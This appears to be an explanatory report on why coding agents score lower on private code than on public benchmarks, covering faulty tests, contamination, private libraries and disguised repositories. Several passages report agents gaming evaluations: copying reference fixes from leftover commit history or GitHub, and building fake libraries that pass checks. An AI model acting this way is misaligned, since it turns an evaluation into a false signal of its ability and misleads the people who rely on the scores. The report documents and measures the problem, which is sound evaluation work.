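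OpenAI had an interest in the result, since its models were well behind Anthropic's on this benchmark. Their developers reported scores of 58.6% for GPT-5.5 and 80.0% for Claude Fable 5. But Aggarwal and Hu (2026), at Purdue University, reached a similar figure in *Spec-Test Coverage Gap*. They gave two language models the description and tests for each task and asked whether every reasonable fix by a competent developer would pass. Both models answered no for 258 of the 731 public tasks, or 35%.

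Aggarwal and Hu also measured this method's error rates. It caught 78% of a sample of SWE-bench Pro tasks known to have overly strict tests, and wrongly flagged 4% of a sample of sound tasks. If those rates held for the whole public set, the true share of tasks with overly strict tests would be about 42%. That estimate is probably too high, because the sound tasks came from SWE-bench Verified and nearly every leading agent solves them, and the method may produce more false alarms on harder tasks.

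All these audits cover the public tasks. Nobody has published an audit of the commercial tasks, and outsiders can't do one because Scale keeps the code private. The commercial tasks went through the same human checks that missed the faults in the public ones, so they very likely have faults too, but the share of faulty tasks could be higher or lower than in the public set.

### How faulty tasks can create or hide a gap

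A model's score depends on how often it resolves sound tasks and how often it passes faulty ones. If *b* is the share of faulty tasks, *s* the model's resolve rate on sound tasks and *g* its pass rate on faulty ones, then:

score = (1 − *b*) × *s* + *b* × *g*

Each of these numbers may differ between the public and commercial sets. The table gives four invented cases, with the public figure first.

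| Case | Faulty tasks | Sound tasks resolved | Faulty tasks passed | Scores | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| More faults in the private set | 30% / 45% | 60% / 60% | 0% / 0% | 42% / 33% | 9 |
| More faults in the public set | 30% / 15% | 60% / 50% | 0% / 0% | 42% / 42.5% | −0.5 |
| Equal faults, real difference in skill | 30% / 30% | 60% / 50% | 0% / 0% | 42% / 35% | 7 |
| Equal faults, memory of public code | 30% / 30% | 60% / 60% | 40% / 10% | 54% / 45% | 9 |

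In the top row, the model is equally good at both kinds of code, and bad tests cause the entire gap in scores. In the next row, the model is ten points worse on private code, but the scores don't show it. Equal shares of faulty tasks also distort the comparison, shrinking a real ten-point difference to seven.

The bottom row shows how contamination can produce a gap between public and private scores when tests are faulty, even if it gives no help on sound tasks. An agent that remembers the original fix knows the unstated function name or error message that a strict test requires, while an agent working on private code has to guess it. This effect may be important on SWE-bench Pro, where agents pass some of the tasks with unstated requirements.

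Faults also lower scores by more points as models improve. Suppose the private set has ten percentage points more unpassable tasks than the public one. A model that resolves 25% of sound tasks loses 2.5 points to this difference, and a model that resolves 80% loses 8 points. The gap between public and private scores could therefore have grown between 2025 and 2026 with no change in how well models handle unfamiliar code.

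Unequal fault rates probably don't explain all of the 2026 gaps, though. If 30% of the public tasks were unpassable and each model were equally skilled on both sets, about 36% of the commercial tasks would have to be unpassable to explain Opus 4.6's drop, and 49% to explain GPT-5.4's. Both models faced the same 276 commercial tasks, so no single percentage can explain both drops. Part of the mismatch could come from chance or from differences in how well each model guesses or remembers unstated details.

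### Agents that copied the fix

Some agents passed public tasks without solving them. The test environments contained the project's later commit history, which included the fix, and agents with open internet access could also find the fix online. *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories* (2026) classifies the leftover history as leakage during the test, not contamination.

The data company Datacurve drew attention to the problem in May 2026, when it launched a rival benchmark, DeepSWE. VentureBeat's *DeepSWE blows up the AI coding leaderboard* reports that Datacurve labelled such passes as cheating. According to Morph, Datacurve found copying by Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 in more than 12% of the tasks it reviewed, and none by GPT-5.4 or GPT-5.5. Separately, a mini-swe-agent user reported a copying rate of 21% for Opus 4.6 on 100 tasks. The maintainers closed that report in March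 2026, but Scale hasn't said which version of the harness it used for each score.

Copying doesn't always change the result, since an agent may copy a fix that it could have written itself. The best evidence of the effect comes from *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026), the paper on Scale's repaired benchmark. It reports that an unnamed frontier model copied the reference solution from GitHub on 351 tasks that counted as resolved. With GitHub blocked, the model still resolved 237 of them. The other 114 account for almost 16 points on a set of 731 tasks, as much as the largest gap in the 2026 scores. The paper also cites a separate repair project in which blocking such leaks turned 186 of one model's passes into failures and only 15 failures into passes.

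The startup code isn't on GitHub, so copying from there can raise only the public score, which would widen the gap between public and commercial scores. The effect of the commit history is less clear, because Scale hasn't said whether the commercial environments also contained it. If they did, an agent could have copied fixes on both sets.

Copying on the public set alone would widen the gap between a model's public and commercial scores, but the matched scores don't show this pattern. Opus 4.6, which Datacurve caught copying, has the smallest gap, and GPT-5.4, which Datacurve didn't catch copying, has the largest. Opus 4.6 may also have copied fixes on the commercial set, which would make its small gap misleading. However, it scored 56.7% on the public set in CAIS's runs, which hid the later history and blocked GitHub. It therefore seems able to match its 51.9% public score on Scale's board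 without copying, although CAIS warns that these safeguards may not be complete.

The analytics firm Artificial Analysis replaced SWE-bench Pro with DeepSWE in its Coding Agent Index in mid-June 2026 because agents could copy solutions to SWE-bench Pro's tasks. The Decoder reports that Codex with GPT-5.5 then rose from 65 to 76 points and overtook Claude Code with Opus 4.8. A later version of the index, described in Artificial Analysis' *Coding Agent Index Methodology*, uses neither benchmark.

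### SWE-bench Pro V2

Scale released a repaired public set, SWE-bench Pro V2, in September 2026. It keeps 642 of the 731 tasks. Dan and colleagues discarded the other 89, which they could not repair or chose not to keep. Of the 642, they repaired 391, and the remaining 251 needed only the grading changes that apply to every task.

The repairs took several rounds. An early automated audit flagged 387 tasks, and engineers revised the descriptions of those tasks. A language model then compared each description with the tests and the reference solution, and another classified failed runs by Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 as caused by the agent or by the task. These two checks together flagged 200 tasks. Twenty-three engineers spent 404 hours deciding which flags were justified. When they changed a description, a second engineer, who had seen neither the original task nor the reference solution, had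 to write a solution from the new description alone. Scale kept the edit only if that solution passed the hidden tests.

With one small exception, the engineers didn't change the hidden tests. If a test required something that the description didn't mention, they added it to the description, unless this would have given the solution away. In one task, agents had to write code to list the applications installed on a Mac. Agents followed the instructions and reported "Sample.app", but the test required "Sample". No agent in the audit passed until the engineers stated that the suffix had to be removed.

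Of the 480 tasks that Scale repaired or discarded, 156 (21% of the original set) had unstated requirements or contradictions. The largest group, 247 tasks, had problems in the grading software or the container. Many of these repairs only restrict grading to the relevant tests, so the total of 480 doesn't mean that two thirds of the old scores were wrong.

Dan and colleagues also blocked ways for agents to copy solutions. The agent can connect only to the model it runs on, and they removed the project's later history. The tests run in a fresh container, which matters because some agents that could not download a missing software library made a fake one that was enough to pass in the environment where they had worked.

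Under these rules, Claude Opus 5 resolved 99.4% of the tasks, or all but four. Fable 5.1 scored 99.1%, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra 96.9%, and the weakest of the eleven systems, Claude Haiku 5.5, 87.2%. On a subset of 51 hard tasks, scores ranged more widely, from 52.9% to 98.0%.

Several of these models had scored far lower on the original tasks, according to their developers. GPT-5.6 Sol went from 64.6% to 95.5%, and Claude Sonnet 5 from 63.2% to 93.2%. Discarding tasks explains only part of the increase, because even if GPT-5.6 Sol had failed all 89 discarded tasks, removing them would have raised its score only to about 74%. The rest comes from the repairs and from differences in harness and settings. Some of the increase may also come from how Scale chose the repairs, since it used failures by Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 to help identify which tasks needed attention.

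Most of the text added to V2's task descriptions supplies an exact value, message, order or function signature that the tests require. V2 is therefore a better test of whether an agent can carry out a complete specification than of whether it can cope with an ordinary company ticket. Agents could also pass by remembering the public fixes. Dan and colleagues acknowledge that these fixes are older than the models, and that their rules only stop an agent from looking them up.

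Their tests of different harnesses suggest that the choice of tasks matters most for the public-private gap. They ran three open-weight models in three harnesses each and found that the task accounted for 32% of the variation in results, the model for 2.7% and the harness for 0.3%. The harness did matter for the weakest model, Inkling, whose scores differed by up to 7.5 points. But a comparison between two different sets of tasks doesn't control for the largest of these three factors, even if it uses the same model and harness for both.

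Scale could reduce that problem by repairing the commercial tasks in the same way and running current models on both sets, but it hasn't published such a test. In October 2026, Scale Labs' *Leaderboards* listed two V2 boards, one for the full set and one for the hard tasks, and both use public repositories. Scale hasn't released results for the held-out set either.

No model with a V2 score appears on the commercial board that Morph copied. The best V2 score is 99.4%, which Opus 5 got on repaired tasks in Anthropic's own harness, Claude Code. The best commercial score is 51.5%, which Muse Spark 1.1 got on unrepaired startup tasks in mini-swe-agent. The 48-point difference doesn't measure the gap between public and private code, because the models, the harnesses and the repairs also differ.

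## Open and closed code compared at Microsoft, and the problem of private libraries

Scale AI's scores show that agents do worse on startup code, but not why. Ahmed, Bird and colleagues came closer to finding a cause in an older and much simpler test at Microsoft, *Studying LLM Performance on Closed- and Open-source Data* (2024). They gave two OpenAI models short pieces of open-source code and of unreleased Microsoft code. The models did about equally well on both in most C# tasks, but in C++ they did clearly worse on Microsoft's code, especially when predicting identifiers, the names programmers give to variables, functions and other parts of a program.

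The study is now mainly of historical interest because it tested language models rather than agents. Each model had one attempt to write a word, a line or a function, and couldn't look at the rest of the codebase or run any code.

### Four tasks in two languages

The open-source code came from the 10,000 most-starred C# and C++ projects with recent commits. The closed code came from Microsoft's largest codebases and included developer tools, online services, desktop software and internal infrastructure. Ahmed and colleagues checked by hand that none of the closed code was open source or came from a product with partly published code. They left out functions longer than 400 tokens (the words, word fragments and symbols that a model splits text into).

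The two models were Code-Davinci-002, which specialised in code, and GPT-3.5-Turbo, a chat model. The first two tasks were to predict the next token and the next line of a function, with 10,000 functions for each language and origin. The other two were to write a comment describing a function and to write a function from its comment, with 1,000 functions each. The prompts for these last two tasks contained four worked examples.

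Each table cell lists the open-source score first and the Microsoft score second. The comment and function scores range from 0 to 100 and measure how closely the model's text resembles the original, not whether the code works.

| Task | Language | Code-Davinci-002 | GPT-3.5-Turbo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next token, exact | C# | 71.3% / 71.6% | 60.6% / 61.8% |
| Next token, exact | C++ | 71.9% / 64.4% | 62.4% / 58.4% |
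| Next line, exact | C# | 24.5% / 25.1% | 17.3% / 16.8% |
| Next line, exact | C++ | 33.5% / 21.6% | 15.3% / 15.1% |
| Comment from function (BLEU-CN) | C# | 21.2 / 22.0 | 13.7 / 14.5 |
| Comment from function (BLEU-CN) | C++ | 26.6 / 16.7 | 14.5 / 10.7 |
| Function from comment (CodeBLEU) | C# | 30.2 / 24.8 | 26.8 / 21.5 |
| Function from comment (CodeBLEU) | C++ | 23.2 / 15.3 | 18.7 / 12.6 |

Code-Davinci-002 lost 7.5 points on C++ tokens and 11.9 points on C++ lines, the latter more than a third of its score. The pattern has exceptions. GPT-3.5-Turbo got C++ lines exactly right about as often on open and closed code, and both models wrote functions about five points less similar to the originals on Microsoft's C# code. Writing functions is the closest of the four tasks to what a coding agent does.

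Public C++ may also have been unusually easy for Code-Davinci-002. The model completed a third of public C++ lines exactly, but only a quarter of public C# lines. On Microsoft's code, the rates were closer, at 21.6% for C++ and 25.1% for C#. Part of the C++ drop could therefore come from the model having memorized popular public projects, or from code that those projects copy from each other, rather than from any difficulty in Microsoft's C++.

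### Identifiers as a cause

To look for a cause, Ahmed and colleagues split the next-token results into identifiers and everything else, such as keywords, operators and brackets. Code-Davinci-002's accuracy on C++ identifiers fell from 59.0% on public code to 46.2% on Microsoft's, and its accuracy on the other tokens fell from 79.8% to 73.9%. In C#, neither figure changed by more than half a percentage point.

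The abstract calls the C++ drop "attributable to differences in identifiers", which is too strong. Identifiers make up only about 36% of the tokens tested. When each group is weighted by its share of tokens, identifiers account for 4.6 points of the drop and other tokens for 3.8. Microsoft's sample had slightly fewer identifiers, which offsets 0.9 points. Ahmed and colleagues suggest that an unfamiliar identifier can also make the tokens after it harder to predict, which is plausible but can't be tested with this breakdown.

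Function length did not differ between public and closed code in either language, so it cannot explain the drop. The model's tokenizer split Microsoft's C++ identifiers into more pieces than public ones, which suggests longer or less common names. C# identifiers showed no such difference. In a two-dimensional map of the code made by another model, public and Microsoft functions overlapped in C# and lay further apart in C++, although distances on such maps are only a rough guide.

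The best of these checks used BM25, a search formula that ranks texts by the words they share with a query. For each Microsoft function, it picked the most similar examples from a pool of public and Microsoft code. In C++, Microsoft code was 4.5% of the pool but 33% of the examples picked. In C#, it was 16% of the pool and 21% of the examples picked. Microsoft's C++ functions therefore shared much more vocabulary with other Microsoft C++ than with public C++, while its C# was much like public C#.

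This evidence is consistent with unfamiliar names making code harder to predict, but it doesn't establish that names are the cause. Old code, or code written to one organisation's habits, could have strange names and also be hard to predict for other reasons. In the body of the paper, Ahmed and colleagues say they "cannot conclusively assert specific causal reasons". A direct test would change only the names, as later experiments on public repositories do.

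### What examples in the prompt recovered

Examples in the prompt can supply company vocabulary that a model lacks. For the comment-writing task, Ahmed and colleagues compared random examples with examples that BM25 picked for their similarity to the function. On Microsoft's C++, similar examples from Microsoft's own code raised Code-Davinci-002's score from 13.1 to 16.7. The score was 17.3 when the pool of examples also included public code, and 14.3 when it included only public code.

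Similar examples helped three times as much on public C++ as on Microsoft's, raising the public score from 15.7 to 26.6 and widening the gap between public and closed code from 2.6 points to 9.9. The public pool held 142,195 examples and Microsoft's only 6,643, so a close match was much easier to find for a public function. The large C++ gap in comment writing may be due as much to the sizes of the two pools as to the model.

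Microsoft's C# benefited much more from public code. Its score was 22.0 with Microsoft examples, 24.8 with public ones and 27.1 with both. Public examples seem to help more when a company's code is closer to public code, and that closeness differed between Microsoft's two languages.

### Libraries that a model has never seen in use

A model can often copy an unfamiliar variable name from a few lines earlier. A company's private library is harder to use, because the model needs information about which functions exist, what arguments they take and what they return.

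In *Private-Library-Oriented Code Generation with Large Language Models*, Zan, Chen and colleagues (2023) use pandas, a popular Python library for data tables, to illustrate the problem. OpenAI's Codex model could use the pandas function `DataFrame.isin`, but it could not call the same function correctly when the researchers wrapped it in a library called monkey, under the name `KnowledgeFrame.iscontain`.

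Zan and colleagues' approach is to consult the documentation before writing code, as a programmer would. One model, APIFinder, searches the library's documentation for functions that match the task, and a person can choose among its top five results. A second model, APICoder, then writes the code with those entries in its prompt. The researchers had no private code to train on, so they trained APIFinder on 31 public Python libraries and hoped the skill would carry over to private ones.

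Two of the four benchmarks adapt existing tests for pandas and NumPy, another well-known library. If monkey is typical, a model that knows pandas needs to learn new names but not a new design. A real internal library, though, may have a design unlike anything in public code.

### PriCoder

Later methods improved the search through the documentation. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) asked in *To See is Not to Master* what would happen if the search were perfect. They wrote 356 tasks for two public Python libraries first released in 2024: ndonnx, for building machine-learning models from array operations, and numba-cuda, for programming graphics processors. The average task needs between four and seven library functions.

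These libraries stand in for private ones, so the models should not already know them. Zhang and colleagues gave three models the name of each function and asked for its exact signature, meaning its arguments and their order. In single attempts, the best model got 0.2% of the signatures right for ndonnx and 7.3% for numba-cuda.

They then put the signature and description of every function that a task needed into the prompt. On the numba-cuda tasks, this raised pass@1 from 30.0% to 39.0% for DeepSeek-V3, the largest model they tested, and from 8.1% to 13.1% for the small Llama 3.1 8B. The models often had the right information but misused it. In one task, according to the description of `ndonnx.multiply`, at least one input had to be an ndonnx array. The prompt also described the function that converts ordinary data, but the model skipped the conversion and the program crashed.

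Zhang and colleagues conclude that a model has to be trained on examples of a library in use. But real examples are scarce for private libraries, and models are bad at inventing them for unfamiliar libraries. When the researchers gave DeepSeek-V3 the full ndonnx documentation and asked for 200 training examples, 46% of the examples had obvious runtime errors and 74% used fewer than four functions.

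PriCoder produces better examples in two stages. It first picks up to five functions from the documentation, favouring those with few examples so far, and has the model write a programming task and a solution. It then has the model merge two or three existing examples into a more complex one. Every example must be valid Python, pass tests that the model writes for it, and pass a review by a model acting as judge. Most rejected examples fail at the tests. For ndonnx, only 15% to 44% of the examples that reached the tests passed. PriCoder then trains the model on the remaining examples, 20,000 for ndonnx and 6,000 for numba-cuda.

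The table shows pass@1 for the three models that Zhang and colleagues trained in their main experiment. "Exact documentation" means descriptions of exactly the functions the task needs.

| Library and model | No help | Exact documentation | PriCoder | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ndonnx, DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B | 20.4% | 38.1% | 48.2% | 55.4% |
| ndonnx, Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 23.4% | 52.6% | 48.0% | 56.4% |
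| ndonnx, Llama 3.1 8B | 15.9% | 30.4% | 32.3% | 36.8% |
| numba-cuda, DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B | 10.6% | 18.0% | 24.1% | 28.7% |
| numba-cuda, Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 16.0% | 25.0% | 35.6% | 38.2% |
| numba-cuda, Llama 3.1 8B | 8.1% | 13.1% | 23.6% | 27.8% |

PriCoder raised pass@1, pass@3 and pass@5 by 13.5 to 31.7 points over the untrained models. Training on examples for one library gave no benefit on the other, so the gains don't come from practice with the task format. Training directly on the library's source code cut Qwen's score on numba-cuda from 16.0% to 2.4%, perhaps because the source shows how the functions work inside and not how other code should call them.

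Documentation helps more than the paper's title suggests, though. Exact documentation more than doubled Qwen's score on ndonnx and worked better there than PriCoder. But the three ordinary retrieval methods that Zhang and colleagues tested found at most 23% of the functions needed for ndonnx and 10% of those for numba-cuda. So a model without special training seldom finds the right functions in a private library, and it often misuses the ones it finds.

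### Whether agents get around the problem

Zhang and colleagues tested models that wrote a short answer without running it, rather than agents, so the models got no error messages. Even when the three small models had the exact documentation, between 77% and 86% of their failed attempts crashed, based on the published rates for passing and for running without an error. An agent would get the error message and could try again, although a program that no longer crashes may still be wrong.

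Agents can also look up how the company's other code calls a function. This probably helps. Qwen's score on numba-cuda rose from 16.0% to 31.0% when its prompt included four similar examples of library use, which was higher than its score with the exact documentation. But those examples came from PriCoder's synthetic set, and real calls in a large codebase may be messier and harder to match to the task.

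The closest tests of agents use other things that a model is unlikely to know well, rather than a company's internal libraries. *AgentScript-Eval* (2026) has 100 tasks in AgentScript, a language that Salesforce's platform uses to define customer-service chatbots and similar agents. The paper describes the language as absent from public training data, though it also cites a public Salesforce guide to the language from 2025.

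Claude Opus 4.8 solved 25% of the tasks when it had to write the program in one go, and 33% when it worked as an agent that could compile, run and revise its program. The share of its programs that compiled rose from 38% to 64%. The agent also faced a stricter test, because its final program had only one run in which to pass every check, while the programs written in one go had three.

One version of the written guidance about the language lowered the agent's score to 14%, and rewriting a single part of it raised the score to 37%, with 98% of programs compiling. Most of the remaining failures were programs that compiled but behaved incorrectly, although the agent could run its program against the grading checks, which agents on SWE-bench Pro cannot do. Writing a program from scratch was by far the hardest kind of task, and no set-up solved more than 17% of these. Results were much better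 for repairing or improving an existing program, which is encouraging for companies because most work on an established codebase starts from code that already runs.

Results with new libraries look much better. In *Can Agents Design Libraries for Agents?*, Orlanski, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had agents write new libraries from a specification, then had other agents use them. The agents using the new libraries passed 84% to 87% of the tests on average, compared with 85% with an established public library and 86% with no library at all. So unfamiliar libraries barely reduced correctness. But no task required a library, and in 11 of the 15 groups of tasks the new libraries copied the design of the public one. AgentScript tasks are different because the program has to be written in AgentScript.

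A company's own libraries are often compulsory too, such as those for logins or payments. An agent that writes its own replacement may pass the hidden tests and still produce a change that no reviewer would accept. The agents in this study did something similar. In a sample of 180 solutions, 41% of the lines that rebuilt library functions duplicated something the library already offered but had hidden or broken.

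Agents' search habits may make this worse on private code. Orlanski and colleagues analysed over 400,000 commands from agents working with well-known libraries. Between 64% and 87% of the agents' search terms looked like names from code, and only 16% to 20% shared a word with the task. The agents were mostly checking for functions they already expected to find. That works for pandas, but an agent has no names to remember from an in-house library, so its guesses may match nothing.

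Running the code doesn't fully replace reading it, either. *Toward Interactive Understanding of Code APIs* (2026) tested whether models could work out what a function does only by calling it. Leading models failed, although they understood written code well. This matters most for internal services that an agent can call but whose source it can't read.

Public frameworks can also be hard to learn. In *ADK Arena* (2026), two models had to build working agents with 51 agent frameworks, and 57% of the results passed all validation checks. The cost per agent varied almost sixfold between frameworks, so both a library's design and its familiarity seem to matter.

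Instructions can change how agents search. When Orlanski and colleagues gave GPT-5.6 Luna no instructions beyond using the library and writing little code, it never came across 36% of the library functions and other named parts that the expert solution used. When they told it to read the documentation first and match each requirement to a library function, that share fell to 5%. The share of tests it passed barely changed, but its programs became shorter and made more use of the library.

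## Public repositories rewritten so that models cannot recognise them

Leading language models can reproduce parts of SWE-bench Verified from memory. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives examples from GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, and explains why OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark. Recall alone doesn't show how much memorisation raises a model's score, because a model that remembers a fix might also have solved the problem without remembering it.

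Researchers have tried to measure how much an agent benefits from familiarity with a repository by disguising well-known ones. They change a project's names and layout, keep its behaviour and the task the same, and run the same agent on both versions. If the rewrite removes only familiarity, the fall in the resolve rate estimates how much familiarity helped. That assumption is doubtful, because a rewrite may also make the code harder to understand.

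### What the models could recite

OpenAI first noticed the problem in its own model. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one of them, from the web framework Django, the hidden tests depend on a parameter called `edit_only`, which the task description doesn't explicitly require. While working on the task, GPT-5.2 wrote that this parameter may have been added around version 4.1 or 4.2 of Django.

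OpenAI then had GPT-5 question the three models about every task in the benchmark. OpenAI gave GPT-5 the task's ID, description, reference solution and tests. GPT-5 had 15 turns to try different prompts, and could write the opening words of the other model's answer. A judge model rated how much new detail about the task each answer contained. In the strongest cases, another judge checked that GPT-5 hadn't revealed too much in its prompts, and people reviewed the examples that OpenAI published.

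The examples differ in how strongly they suggest that a model had seen the fix. Gemini 3 Flash received only a task's ID and a request for its text and solution, yet it produced the substance of the bug report and the correct change to Django's username check, down to the line numbers. GPT-5.2 got a hint that Django "shouldn't make a database query when username is None", which gives away half of the fix, but it correctly added that the fix also checks for a missing password. Opus 4.5 quoted a comment and four lines of code that the real fix deleted from the astronomy library Astropy. However, the prompt had already described the behaviour that the fix stopped, and Opus could have learned the lines from Astropy's old source code without seeing the fix.

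These results are good evidence that the models trained on at least some of the tasks or their solutions. OpenAI doesn't report how many tasks showed strong recall, or how much recall raised any score, but it says that models that have seen a task are more likely to solve it because they know details that the tests require and the description omits. OpenAI audited 138 of the hardest tasks, which its o3 model did not consistently solve, and found serious faults in the tests or descriptions of 59.4% of them.

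The same procedure found fewer and milder cases on SWE-bench Pro, where no model reproduced a complete fix. Word-for-word recall is therefore a weaker explanation for the gap between SWE-bench Pro's public and commercial sets than it would be for a gap measured on SWE-bench Verified.

*Schrödinger's Code Repository*, by Chen, Yang and colleagues, measures how often models recall details of a task. Human experts broke each issue into pieces of information and revealed them one round at a time, from general to specific, to a model that couldn't see the repository. After each round, the experts checked whether the model's answer contained any task-specific details they hadn't yet revealed. Every model recalled such details on more than 65% of the tasks, and recalled part of the patch or the tests on more than 18%.

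The lower figure is the better measure of remembered solutions. Chen and colleagues count a correct file name as recall, but a model familiar with Django can often infer which file contains the bug. Liang and colleagues' earlier test, in which models name the faulty file, has the same weakness. *Cross-Context Verification* (2026) reports that the top scores on that test were 76% for the benchmark and 53% for outside repositories, so models can often name the file without having seen the task in a benchmark.

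Some model developers now try to correct for memorisation. According to *SWE Atlas* (2026), Anthropic screened three SWE-bench sets for signs of memorisation and left the suspect tasks out of its headline scores for Claude Opus 4.7. Leaving out those tasks doesn't correct for the model's familiarity with the repositories.

### How SchrodingerRepo disguises a task

Chen and colleagues built SchrodingerRepo, a system that changes SWE-bench Verified tasks in four ways. It generates new versions from random seeds, so there is no single fixed copy for a model to train on.

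The system first uses a language model to paraphrase and reorder the task description, and to drop details such as identifiers if the task doesn't need them. Another model checks that nothing essential is missing, and an engineer reviews the result.

The system next replaces the names of the project's own files, modules, classes, functions and module-level variables, but not Python's built-in names or those of outside libraries. It splits each name into parts and replaces each part consistently, so if Django's `QuerySet` becomes `LedgerSuite`, `Query` also becomes `Ledger` in other names. The files on disk keep their original names, but a translator between the agent and the repository puts the new names into everything the agent reads and converts the agent's commands back before they run.

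The system also shuffles the order of functions and classes within a file, and of methods within a class. It never moves a definition ahead of something that the definition needs when the file loads. Finally, an agent rewrites the code around the bug to do the same thing in a different way, leaving the bug in place. To save computing costs, Chen and colleagues shuffled only files that the reference solution changes, and rewrote only code related to that solution.

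The shuffled and rewritten versions were checked by running the benchmark's tests. Tests that passed on the original code still had to pass, and the tests for the bug still had to fail. For each of the four changes, people also compared 100 random samples with the originals and confirmed that both versions described the same task and gave equivalent information.

Relying on the translator may put agents at a disadvantage. An agent often has to name a new function, and it will probably follow the project's naming habits, which the disguise has changed. The translator only reverses names that it has already shown the agent, so it may have no original name to convert the new one to. That matters when the hidden tests use the original developers' name, as in one of OpenAI's examples from SWE-bench Verified, where the tests import a function called `get_annotation` that is not in the task description.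 Chen and colleagues don't report how often such mismatches occurred.

### Names matter most

All four models ran in mini-swe-agent with a limit of 250 actions per task. The table gives pass@1 for the original tasks, for each change on its own, and for all four changes together. The scores for changed tasks are averages over three versions of each task.

| Model | Original | Reworded description | New names | New order | Rewritten code | All four |
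|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 44.6% | 44.6% | 37.2% | 43.0% | 43.4% | 36.2% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 46.8% | 46.8% | 40.4% | 43.4% | 44.6% | 35.6% |
| DeepSeek-v4-Flash | 72.8% | 70.8% | 66.8% | 72.0% | 70.0% | 66.8% |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | 56.7% | not tested | not tested | not tested | not tested | 42.3% |

Fully disguising the repositories lowered scores by between 6.0 points (DeepSeek) and 14.4 points (Gemini). Relative to the original scores, the drop was 8% for DeepSeek, 19% for GPT-5.1, 24% for GPT-5.4-mini and 25% for Gemini.

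Renaming caused most of the drop in scores. On its own, it lowered GPT-5.1's score by 7.4 points, GPT-5.4-mini's by 6.4 and DeepSeek's by 6.0. For DeepSeek, that is as large as the drop from all four changes together. This fits the Microsoft result on C++ identifiers.

Rewording the issue description had no effect on either GPT model. The models don't seem to depend on an issue's familiar wording, though they may still recognise a reworded issue.

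Gemini's 14.4-point drop is not directly comparable with the other drops, because Chen and colleagues tested Gemini only on the 300 tasks with the strongest evidence of recall. One would expect a large drop on those tasks if memory matters. Results for Gemini on the other 200 tasks would have been a useful comparison, since the disguise should lower the score much less where there is little to remember.

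Chen and colleagues don't report repeating their recall test on the rewritten tasks, so it is also unclear how well the rewriting prevents recognition. A model might still recognise Django from how its parts fit together, and use what it remembers. In that case, the drop would underestimate how much familiarity helps.

### More searching for the same fix

Rewriting the repositories affected the agents' effort more than their scores. GPT-5.4-mini's average number of actions per task rose from 11 to 20, and DeepSeek's from 46 to 100. The models read 2.4 to 3.6 times as many tokens.

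Exploration accounted for 81.6% of the extra actions by GPT-5.4-mini and 83.6% of those by DeepSeek, the two models that Chen and colleagues report in detail. It includes moving around the repository, searching, reading files, and running code to see what it does. It's hard to tell whether these shares are unusual without the same breakdown for the original runs. If agents already spent 80% of their actions on exploration in those runs, they may just be doing more of everything.

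In one task, the agent had to fix a bug in Django. Django generates display methods for certain fields, and the bug made it overwrite a method that the programmer had written. On the original code, the agent listed the repository, searched for `get_.*_display` in the right folder and found the faulty file almost at once. In the disguised version, that method pattern became `render_%s_label`, and the file was in a folder called `storage_engine`. The agent listed the Python files, searched both code and tests, and built a small reproduction of the bug to confirm the location. It submitted the same fix for both versions, but took 37 actions on the original and 217 on the disguised one.

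DeepSeek explored much more than GPT-5.4-mini and lost a smaller share of its score. Chen and colleagues suggest that more exploration lets an agent find out what it doesn't know about a repository. They may be right, but DeepSeek also started with a much higher score, and a comparison of two models can't separate the effect of exploration from that of general ability. An agent that explores more may also cost a company more per task on private code, even if it resolves nearly as many tasks.

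The disguise had a smaller effect on how well models answered questions about code. Chen and colleagues asked the same two models 144 questions about three public projects. GPT-5.4-mini's average score fell from 70.4 to 65.7, again mostly because of the new names. DeepSeek's fell by about half a point, but it took 43% more actions to answer the questions.

### Whether the rewritten code is harder for anyone

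Part of the drop may come from worse names. Good names tell a reader what the code does, and a replacement can lose that information even if it is a sensible English word. A class called `LedgerSuite` that holds database queries would puzzle even a programmer who had never seen Django.

One way to check would be to have programmers solve tasks in both versions and compare their success and speed. Chen and colleagues' human reviewers only confirmed that the versions were equivalent.

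A control experiment used 110 tasks from the March 2026 edition of SWE-rebench, a benchmark that keeps collecting new issues from public projects. All the tasks date from after GPT-5.4-mini's release, so the model can't have trained on their solutions. If the disguise simply makes code harder to work with, it should lower the score here too, but GPT-5.4-mini scored 17.27% on both the original and disguised versions.

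The two drops can be combined into an estimate of what familiarity is worth. With F for the resolve rate on familiar tasks, N for the rate on new tasks, and a prime for the disguised versions:

value of familiarity = (F − F′) − (N − N′)

For GPT-5.4-mini, this gives (46.8 − 35.6) − (17.3 − 17.3), or 11.2 points. Chen and colleagues conclude that the disguise doesn't make tasks harder to solve.

The control is too small for such a firm conclusion. The 17.27% rate is 19 of 110 tasks. If GPT-5.4-mini had lost the same share of its score as on SWE-bench Verified, it would have resolved only four or five fewer tasks, a drop that chance could easily hide. Treating the original and disguised runs as separate samples gives the 11.2-point difference a margin of error of about plus or minus 12 points. The true margin is probably narrower because both runs used the same tasks, but calculating it would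 require the results for each task. The other three models had no control of this kind.

The new tasks also differ from the old ones in difficulty. GPT-5.4-mini resolved fewer than a fifth of them, and those may have been simple enough to resolve however the repository was rewritten.

The number of actions an agent takes is perhaps better evidence of recognition than its score. The disguise increased GPT-5.4-mini's actions by 76% on SWE-bench Verified but by only 8% on the new tasks. If names like `LedgerSuite` were the main obstacle, the two increases should have been about equal. Chen and colleagues also saw larger increases in old, popular repositories, which models are more likely to know.

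The control prevents models from recalling the tasks, but they keep some familiarity with the repositories, which are public. A better test would apply the same rewriting to code that was never public, such as the startup repositories in SWE-bench Pro.

### Smaller drops from changes that keep the names

In *A Jagged Frontier*, Mahmud, Gupta and colleagues (2026) made public code more awkward but renamed only its local variables, which exist inside a single function. Their 14 kinds of change include swapping the two branches of a condition, adding double negatives, splitting text strings, and inserting code that never runs. They also planted decoys, such as unused methods named after words in the issue, to mislead agents that search for those words.

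Each agent ran 20 times on an original task and once on each of 20 altered versions, to separate the effect of the changes from ordinary variation between runs. The experiment covered 28 tasks from SWE-bench Verified and 26 from SWE-bench Pro, with four models in two harnesses, giving 16 combinations of model, harness and benchmark.

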